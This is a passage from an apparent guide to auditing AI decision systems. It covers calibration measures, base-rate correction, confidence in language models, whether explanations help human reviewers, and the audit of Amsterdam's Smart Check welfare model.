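The model's stated confidence implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved 9. Its ranking was still useful, with an AUC of 71%. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it had rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the ratings to decide which conjecture to try first, but not to decide whether any conjecture was worth a month of computing.

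### Measuring the gap

Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The first group is 20 points overconfident and the second is exactly right. Expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each group b by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average confidence in b − share right in b|.

Here that is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.10.

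The measured error depends on how the auditor groups the answers. If 80 of the answers at 60% had been right instead of 60, each group would be off by 20 points and the error would be 0.20. But if the auditor put all 200 answers into one group, average confidence would be 75%, 150 answers would be right, and the error would be zero. Very small groups inflate the error, because chance differences count towards it. With ten answers in each group, all given at 70%, even a perfectly calibrated system would get an error of about 0.11 on average. The auditor should therefore choose the groups before seeing the results, and publish the figures for each group.

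The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, a system that states p can expect a score of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q),

which is lowest when p equals q. The system therefore does best by stating the true chance. The second term depends on how uncertain the answers are, so a low Brier score can come from good calibration, from being right most of the time, or from both.

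The 200 answers above have a Brier score of 0.245. Changing the first group's 90% to 70% would improve it to 0.225. Giving 65% for every answer would score 0.2275, so the uncorrected system does worse than a calibrated one whose confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT also did worse than a constant estimate on the mathematical conjectures. Its Brier score was 0.351, while 50% for everything would have scored 0.25 and 10% for everything about 0.09.

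### Tests, and groups that cancel out

Chance also affects these figures. For 100 answers given with 90% confidence, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or 3 percentage points, so a calibrated system would usually get between 84 and 96 right. Getting 87 right is no evidence of overconfidence, but 70 is far outside the range.

A formal test combines the groups:

χ² = Σ (number right − number expected)² / [n_b p_b (1 − p_b)],

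where p_b is the confidence stated in group b. The first group contributes 20²/9, or 44, and the second contributes nothing. With two groups, a calibrated system would exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. Another common test fits a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the log-odds of the stated probabilities, ln[p/(1 − p)]. The slope should be 1 and the intercept 0. A slope below 1 means that the probabilities are too extreme in both directions.

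These tests assume that the cases are independent. On that assumption, Khaitan and colleagues calculated that a calibrated model would have about a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of solving so few conjectures. Some of the conjectures were closely linked, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. Sample size matters more in ordinary audits. A test on 50 cases can miss serious overconfidence, while a test on a million will reject a model that is off by half a percentage point, so the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, with its confidence interval, is more useful than a pass or fail.

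A system can also pass overall because errors in different groups cancel out. Suppose the lender's model gives each of 200 applicants a 30% chance of default, and 60 of them do default. The overall rate matches the prediction, but if 40 of the 60 were among the 100 northerners, the model's estimate was 10 points too low for the north and 10 points too high for the south. The auditor should compare predicted and actual rates for each group of people, as in the earlier measure of fairness, and also for each type of case.

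### When the base rate changes

A calibrated model can become miscalibrated when it is used in a new place. Developers also cause miscalibration when they train a credit model on equal numbers of defaulters and borrowers who repay, because defaulters are rare in real life.

Take 100 training cases with a score of 0.6, from data in which half of all borrowers defaulted. Sixty of them defaulted and 40 repaid. Where only 10% of borrowers default, defaulters are a fifth as common as in the training data, so the 60 become 12. Good borrowers make up 90% instead of 50%, so the 40 become 72. Of these 84 people, 12 default, and the score of 0.6 now means about 14%. In general, if the base rate changes from b to b′, the corrected probability is

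p′ = p(b′/b) / [p(b′/b) + (1 − p)(1 − b′)/(1 − b)].

The difference can reverse a decision. Given its costs, the lender should refuse anyone with a default risk above 20%, so it would refuse this applicant at 60% and approve them at 14%. An auditor who looked only at AUC would miss the error, because the correction keeps the scores in the same order.

The formula is valid only if defaulters look the same in both places, and people who repay do too. A recession that causes previously safe borrowers to default would violate this, and the lender would need data on who repaid and who defaulted under the new conditions.

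With such outcomes, the lender can recalibrate the model without retraining it. When there are two possible outcomes, temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number chosen to fit the new data. Dividing by 2, for example, turns 95% into 81%. Platt scaling also adds a constant, so it can correct a model whose probabilities are all too high. Isotonic regression can fit any step function that never decreases, but it needs more data. The auditor has to test the correction on cases that weren't used to fit it.

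Errors in stated confidence matter most near the threshold for acting on it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) assumes that missing a cyberattack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so staff should investigate any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. An auditor who put every alert between 0% and 20% in one group couldn't tell whether that threshold was in the right place.

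### The audit of decision models

The models in Delaunay's tests of explanations return probabilities instead of text, so their confidence looks easy to use. Delaunay audited those probabilities for seven models in the same study, published in November 2026.

The software that runs them, Ollama, returns a separate figure called "confidence". Delaunay worked out that this is only the top probability on a different scale:

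confidence = (top probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of options. For probabilities of 89.6%, 6.1% and 4.3%, it gives 84.4%. A slightly earlier version of Ollama used another formula, which gives 63.2%. If a hospital had told its software to refer every case below 70% to a doctor, the update would have changed which patients a doctor saw, with no change in the model.

Combining options causes another error. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, and the user treats the last two as the same answer, that answer has a probability of 60%. The confidence figure is still 10%, because Ollama calculated it before the user combined the answers.

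How well the probabilities were calibrated varied by task. Laya-421M had a calibration error of 0.052 when deciding whether one ordinary sentence followed from another, but 0.178 on pairs designed to mislead models that just match words. Models with at least 3 billion parameters did much better on the misleading pairs. The table shows the effect of recalibration. The last row is for a general language model that wrote its probabilities as text.

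| Model | Task | Accuracy | ECE before | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-421M | Misleading sentence pairs | 73.7% | 0.178 | 0.098 | 0.050 |
| Tev1-0.8B | Misleading sentence pairs | 67.7% | 0.189 | 0.037 | 0.046 |
| Tev1-4B | Emergency-room notes | 98.0% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Ordinary sentence pairs | 90.7% | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.007 |

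Recalibration made Tev1-0.8B's stated probabilities match its accuracy, but the model still got about a third of the misleading pairs wrong. The larger models were underconfident on the emergency notes. Clef-27B, for example, classified all 300 correctly with an average confidence of about 93%.

Some apparent miscalibration came from the wording of the question. Asked "Does the patient require immediate care?", Tev1-4B answered yes both for patients who needed resuscitation and for urgent but stable patients, whom the answer key counted as no. Its accuracy was 66.7% and its calibration error was 0.269. Rewording the question to specify that only life-saving resuscitation counted raised accuracy to 88.7% and reduced the error to 0.070. Laya-421M had the lowest error of six models on the original question, 0.025, but it answered no for 85% of patients and missed two thirds of the most serious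 emergencies.

The notes were invented, and each level of urgency made up a third of them. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of needing resuscitation, and this figure is calibrated on these notes. In a department where one patient in 50 needs resuscitation, the formula above would lower it to about 27%.

### Prediction sets

A system can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers. Conformal prediction, a method for building these sets, guarantees how often they include the right answer, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

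Suppose a hospital has 99 past notes that experts have classified and that were not used to train the model. The hospital records the probability the model gave to the correct category for each note, then finds the tenth lowest of these probabilities, say 25%. For a new patient, the system lists every category with a probability of at least 25%. If the model gives 60% to "immediate", 30% to "urgent" and 10% to "non-urgent", the system lists "immediate" and "urgent".

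If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability the model gives to that patient's correct category is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It has a 10% chance of being among the ten lowest, so

P(correct category is in the set) ≥ 90%.

The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their statistics. A flu epidemic or a move to another hospital can violate this requirement. The guarantee also holds only on average across patients. If one patient in ten is a child, the sets could include the right category for 94% of adults and 54% of children and still reach 90% overall. A set that lists every category always includes the right one, so the auditor should report the size of the sets as well as their coverage.

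### Three ways to get confidence from a language model

When a model can write any answer it likes, there is no fixed list of options with probabilities attached. Auditors use three substitutes.

| Source | How the auditor gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Reads the probabilities the model gave to the words or word pieces in its answer | Many vendors don't provide them, and they depend on the text before the answer |
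| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a percentage | The percentage is itself generated text |
| Agreement | Asks the same question many times and counts the most common answer | Expensive, and a repeated mistake looks like certainty |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the model's initial training on text, its token probabilities closely matched how often its answers were correct. They matched less closely after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred answers.

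Stated confidence is the easiest measure of confidence to get, but it is often too high. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models vary. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers from clean documents with at least 90% confidence. On those answers, its confidence averaged 98.5% and its accuracy was 82.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean documents and slightly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

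ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier score, 0.103, about the same as one human volunteer's 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is the score for guessing at random and stating 25% each time. Newer models weren't always better, and the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. Because the Brier score also rewards being right, this isn't a pure ranking of calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

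Studies disagree about which source of confidence is best, and Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason. Using five open models and four sets of questions, they kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probabilities. Token probabilities had an average AUC of 57% when the answer followed the bare question and 76% when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence averaged 70%. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the preceding text clearly reversed which source had the lower calibration error. An audit that reports confidence from token probabilities therefore has to include the exact prompt.

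The language of the questions can also affect which measure of confidence is better calibrated. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages and found a calibration error of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. In English the two were about equally well calibrated, so a company that tested only in English would have no reason to prefer either.

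Checking whether repeated answers agree works well when a model makes up answers at random. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one researcher's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. The check works badly when the model repeats the same mistake. Asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered two or three each time. The auditor also needs to group answers by meaning, as *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes, so that "3 May" and "May 3rd" count as the same answer.

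*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that reduced calibration error for token probabilities, stated confidence, and a mixture of stated confidence and agreement. For the mixture, the error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. After training, the error on unfamiliar questions was as large as the original error on familiar ones, so the lender would still need to test such a model on loan applications.

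### Why models guess

Good calibration prevents few mistakes if a system answers every question, so an auditor should check whether the system declines to answer when its confidence is low. If the system with 200 answers had kept only those it gave with 90% confidence, it would have answered half the questions and been right 70% of the time instead of 65%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that the usual way of grading models favors guessing over answering "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Developers select and tune models to do well on such tests.

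*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Ranking by accuracy still puts it slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

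Their remedy is to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A penalty of 1 point makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 SimpleQA questions and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, it reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy. When the question stated how it would be graded, the safeguard improved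 every model's score at every penalty.

The arithmetic about guessing is not in dispute, but it is harder to establish that test scores explain why models still guess when they don't know the answer, since developers also have commercial reasons to prefer a model that always has an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models moderate credit for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance. This offers some support for the claim, because it shows that rewards change how often models guess.

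An auditor can set the penalty for a wrong answer to reflect the harm it would do in the real decision. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested products that look up documents before answering, and deducted 4 points for each wrong answer, which makes answering worthwhile at 80% confidence or more. The products weren't told about the penalty, so the test measured how they behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty, which tests whether a model can adjust when told the stakes. The lender needs the test without a stated penalty for a product it will use unchanged, and the test with one if it plans to write its own instructions.

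How abstentions are handled also matters. In another of Delaunay's tests, Qwen3.5-4B reasoned in writing about whether each of 300 messages was an attempt to hijack an AI system. It reached its length limit before answering on 63 of them, 59 of which were attacks. The test treated a missing answer as "harmless", so those attacks would have got through.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these checks require knowing which answers were right. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more consistent, points out that the model can't supply that information itself. Many recommendations, including all of the lender's refusals, have no recorded right answer. The auditor can ask several experienced underwriters to judge the same applications without seeing the model's advice, but this shows only whether the model's confidence matches their agreement.

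Judging whether a model's answer is correct can be difficult even in mathematics, where a computer can check the proof. Khaitan and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their 100 conjectures. Eight already had solutions before the model gave its final probabilities, and five either had no clear true-or-false answer or left out a condition. In two of those five, the model correctly answered the question as written, but mathematicians had meant to ask a different one, so someone had to decide whether to count these answers as successes.

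Outcomes can also arrive too late to be useful, because the lender may have replaced the model by the time it knows who defaulted. Testing on older loans is quicker, but a language model's training data may include accounts of a recession that followed those loans. Its confidence would then seem to match its accuracy more closely than it will on new applications.

Confidence is harder to state for a long answer, because one percentage can't describe every claim in it. If a report contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 36%. Kalai and colleagues (2025) count an answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood, but they accept that it would be natural to count the number of falsehoods.

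The auditor can instead split the advice into separate claims, ask the model for its confidence in each, and check them one by one. The auditor then needs to assess the easy claims separately. If 18 of 20 claims repeat facts from the application and the other two predict the borrower's future, the model could be right about 95% of its claims while getting only half of its predictions right.

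## Whether explanations and confidence figures help the people who use them

When the lender's software only makes recommendations and a loan officer decides, a true reason or a calibrated confidence figure is useful only if it helps the officer decide better. In 2018 Guszcza and colleagues asked whether a system "adequately" reports its reasoning and confidence, which depends on who reads the report.

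To test whether explanations and confidence figures help users, researchers give people cases whose right answers are known. Some people decide alone, some see the system's recommendation, and some see the recommendation with an explanation or a confidence figure. The researchers then count how often each group that sees recommendations accepts right ones and rejects wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance.

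Asking people whether they trust the system is a poor substitute for measuring how often they follow its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Overall accuracy can also mislead. Suppose the lender's officers review 100 applications, and the software is right on 80 of them.

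| | Recommendation only | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Right decisions | 74 | 78 |

The explanation improved the officers' accuracy by 4 points, but only because they accepted more recommendations, both correct and incorrect. As a result, they caught fewer of the software's mistakes. If a recession cut the software's accuracy to 50% and the officers still accepted correct and incorrect recommendations at the same rates, they would be right 65% of the time without the explanation and 60% with it.

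### The parole experiment

Daish, Dix and colleagues paid 48 American laypeople to grant or deny parole (*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, November 2026). The profiles came from the COMPAS records, but the researchers edited them so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, against whom, and which inputs contributed most.

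For each participant, Daish and colleagues calculated the difference in accuracy between decisions about Black and White candidates, ignoring its direction. The average difference fell from 27 points when people decided alone to 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. Seven of the ten race and sex gaps they measured differed significantly between the three conditions. They concluded that the charts made people fairer than when they decided alone, and marginally fairer than with recommendations alone.

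However, the gap would have shrunk anyway, because it depends on how many decisions each person makes. Someone who judges four Black and four White candidates might by luck get three right in one group and two in the other, which counts as a gap of 25 points. The last column below shows the average gap for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, roughly the participants' accuracy in all three conditions.

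| Condition | Decisions per person | Average race gap in accuracy | Gap expected with no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| With recommendations | 16 | 17 points | 19 points |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11 points | 14 points |

So the result is weak evidence that the charts made anyone fairer, or that the participants were biased to begin with. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and found that the different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic. Giving everyone the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

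The study also reported that the precision of parole denials rose from 45% to 63%. But half the candidates reoffended, so if people deciding alone were right 60% of the time, more than half of their denials must have been right. The 45% may come from averaging in participants who rarely denied parole.

The charts couldn't have helped anyone predict reoffending, because a random number generator produced them, and the recommendations were right only half the time by design. Participants also found the system harder to use with the charts.

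### Doctors and explanations

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a larger experiment, in which explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. The 457 participants, from 13 US states, read case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, including test results and chest X-rays, and diagnosed the cause. They were right 73% of the time without AI. A normal model raised this by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations. That difference of about 2 points could easily be due to chance, and even a gain of 7.2 points, the top of its 95% interval, would not have offset the 11.3-point loss.

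The explanations highlighted the information the model used. When the model was biased, they showed that it relied on irrelevant details, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but the explanations did not restore most of the lost accuracy.

Even with an ordinary model, explanations may add little to the recommendation. In an experiment covered by the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant.

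Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 20 cases to 101 US radiologists, some of whom had help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

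Part of this advantage may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The advantage remained in a regression that adjusted for this, but it was not significant in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists accepted about 30% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when it gave only the diagnosis. This comparison gives little support to the researchers' view that the reasoning helped doctors spot errors. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses in order, radiologists accepted a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time. The researchers suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities.

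### Explanations as persuasion

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found the same pattern as in the lender's table. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Participants got advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. When the advice came with an explanation, they accepted right advice more often (75% of the time, up from 70%). They rejected wrong advice 38% of the time, compared with 40% without an explanation, a change that could be due to chance.

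Some participants also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. This raised acceptance of right advice by 5 points but lowered rejection of wrong advice by 6 points. People became more willing to follow the AI when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not they agreed.

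Even the group with both additions made the right decision only 67% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI. An auditor who reported only that explanations raised accuracy would miss this, so the auditor should also compare the accuracy of people using the system with that of the system alone.

### When the recommendations are biased

Employers often rely on a human reviewer to catch discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how well this works by having 528 paid online participants act as recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two were White men, two were equally qualified men of another race, and the fifth was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose two men of one race and one of the other. The table shows the results for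 high-status jobs.

| AI recommended | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% |
| Only the non-White candidates | 9% |

When the recommendations had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices were not significantly different from the AI's. Thinking the recommendations were poor only partly protected participants from their influence. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates than when they had no AI.

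The candidates in Wilson and colleagues' study were equally qualified, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie and didn't mean choosing a weaker candidate. Recruiters might resist more if the AI passed over someone who was clearly better. The study also didn't test explanations or confidence figures.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) showed explanations to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant for a job or loan from each of 12 pairs. One AI model used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while another ignored both. The screen showed how each model graded every characteristic, and the researchers warned participants that relying on the first model could lead them to discriminate.

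The professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither closely. They chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the grades clearly favoured that person. This was still enough to change the outcome, since professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men. The warning doesn't seem to have worked, but the professionals also had a financial reason to ignore it. Their pay depended on the chosen applicant's performance, and most would have earned more by following either model. Every participant with an AI model saw the grades, so Gaudeul and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of showing them.

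People can still improve on a biased system in some settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) used data from a recruitment platform and found that recruiters' lists of candidates were fairer by gender than lists made by AI alone, especially when the recruiters deliberated more.

### Confidence figures

Few experiments directly compare explanations with confidence figures. Daish and colleagues summarise two earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues found that explanations other than a confidence figure could have no significant effect on trust and could make decisions less accurate. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice but did not make them more accurate.

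In principle, a confidence figure can show people which recommendations to question, provided it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. Suppose the lender's software makes 60 recommendations with 95% confidence, of which 57 are right, and 40 with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. An officer who always followed the software would be right 81 times. An officer who accepted the first group and decided the other 40 cases alone would be right 85 times if their accuracy on those cases was 70%, but only 77 times if it was 50%. So even a perfectly calibrated figure helps only if officers do better than the software on the low-confidence cases.

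Showing the system's answer on low-confidence cases can also influence the person checking it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 such cases, of which the model had got only 46 right. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy on average, but most where the model was already right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those 46 cases and by 5.3 points on the 76 the model had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not significant.

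Seeing AI advice can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. People gave more wrong answers and felt more confident. Rewarding accuracy only partly reversed the effect. If the lender expects officers to refer doubtful applications to a senior colleague, an auditor should check whether officers refer them less often once they can see the AI's recommendations.

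### Numbers or words

Language models often express confidence in words such as "likely", which people interpret differently. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites a 1982 study in which the middle half of the estimates for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. If a model tells the lender's officers that an applicant is "unlikely" to default, one officer may take this to mean a 10% chance and another a 25% chance. If the threshold for refusing a loan is a 20% chance of default, the first officer would approve the loan and the second would refuse it.

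*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign higher probabilities to expressions such as "unlikely" than people typically do. Agreeing on definitions might not solve the problem, because in *Words or Numbers?* (2025), verbal expressions led to less rational decisions even after the researchers accounted for how accurately people translated them into numbers.

Numbers seem better for a decision with a threshold. But *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that they can suggest more precision than the system has, and that people less comfortable with numbers may misread them. An auditor can ask staff what they think a figure means and then test whether changing it from 60% to 95% changes their decisions.

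### Testing the system with its own staff

The most useful test would have the lender's own officers review old applications whose outcomes the auditor knows, using their normal screens and time limits. It should include enough wrong recommendations to measure how often officers reject them. Detecting a fall in that rate from 40% to 30% takes roughly 350 wrong recommendations in each group, and more if each officer handles many of them. If the software is right 90% of the time, getting that many would take about 3,500 ordinary cases per group. The auditor will therefore probably need to add extra wrong recommendations, though too many could make the officers unusually suspicious.

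Some of those errors should fall mainly on one group of applicants, to test whether officers notice bias. The auditor can also scramble some of the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers mixed up the explanations for recommended insulin doses without telling the doctors. If officers accept recommendations just as readily with scrambled explanations, they probably aren't using the content of the explanations.

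Auditors could also test whether it helps users to be told plainly what information the system lacks. Google's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a running app that warns users after dark that its routes don't take street lighting into account. The lender's software might similarly show a note that it has no record of an applicant's new job, which the officer could then ask about.

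Testing on paid online participants is cheaper than testing on professionals, but the results may not carry over. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and online participants 76%. With written reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

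Experiments with professionals also differ somewhat from real work. Those in Gaudeul and colleagues' study predicted how strangers would do at adding numbers or repaying money in a game, and some said afterwards that they needed feedback on whether AI-supported decisions turned out to be right. Outside researchers rarely get closer to real work than this. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of Wilson's co-authors, said it was "almost impossible" to get access to real hiring data.

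An auditor working for the lender could get closer to an answer by showing explanations to a random half of the officers for a few months and comparing their decisions with those of the other half. But the auditor can't plant wrong recommendations in live applications, because a real person might be refused a loan. The auditor can therefore study only the mistakes the software makes on its own, and the lender never finds out which of its refusals were wrong.

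## Amsterdam's welfare model, audited from design to pilot

The lender in these examples is fictional, but Amsterdam put a real system through most of the same checks. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that needed a closer look. In 2023 it piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications and then abandoned it. The fullest technical account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that repeated much of the city's analysis with the city's help.

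### Aim, inputs and label

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. Its investigators can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and visit homes unannounced. More than half of investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city also hoped to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

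The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so that staff can see where a score came from. It used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system, describes three steps after a flag: one enforcement officer checked whether it was justified, a second investigated, and someone from another department made the decision.

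The training label was the weakest part of the design. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which applications were "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, an academic whom the city consulted, points out that a model trained on such records can inherit the caseworkers' biases. Making the model readable doesn't remove this risk, because staff could see how much an applicant's addresses added to the score, but not whether the link between addresses and the label came from the applicants or from the caseworkers who had judged them.

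### One model, two directions of bias

Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrong among those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures show a bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that the model was too quick to flag Dutch ones. The base rates, which depend on caseworkers' judgments, partly explain this disagreement. Dividing 17.7 by 43.9 from the table shows that about 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were labeled as having nothing worth investigating, compared with 53% of the Dutch. With a gap like that, an imperfect model can't treat both groups equally on every measure. But the model also caught 59% of the investigation-worthy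 cases among non-Dutch applicants and only 44% among Dutch ones, so base rates don't explain the whole difference in false positive rates.

The city decided to equalise the third measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flags, because it wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth measure as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the model's predictions. The third measure is also easier to calculate, because an auditor needs to investigate only the flagged applications. To calculate a false positive rate, the auditor would also need to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

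The choice has a drawback, though. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of both groups, the false positive rate would have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants with nothing to hide would still have been more likely to be flagged.

### Reweighting the training cases

The city then ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-investigate those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

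To correct the model, the developers changed how much each training case counted. The standard method, included in the toolkit described in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), balances the weights across combinations of group and label. Suppose each group has 100 training cases, and the label marks 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western cases as worth investigating.

| Cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
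|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
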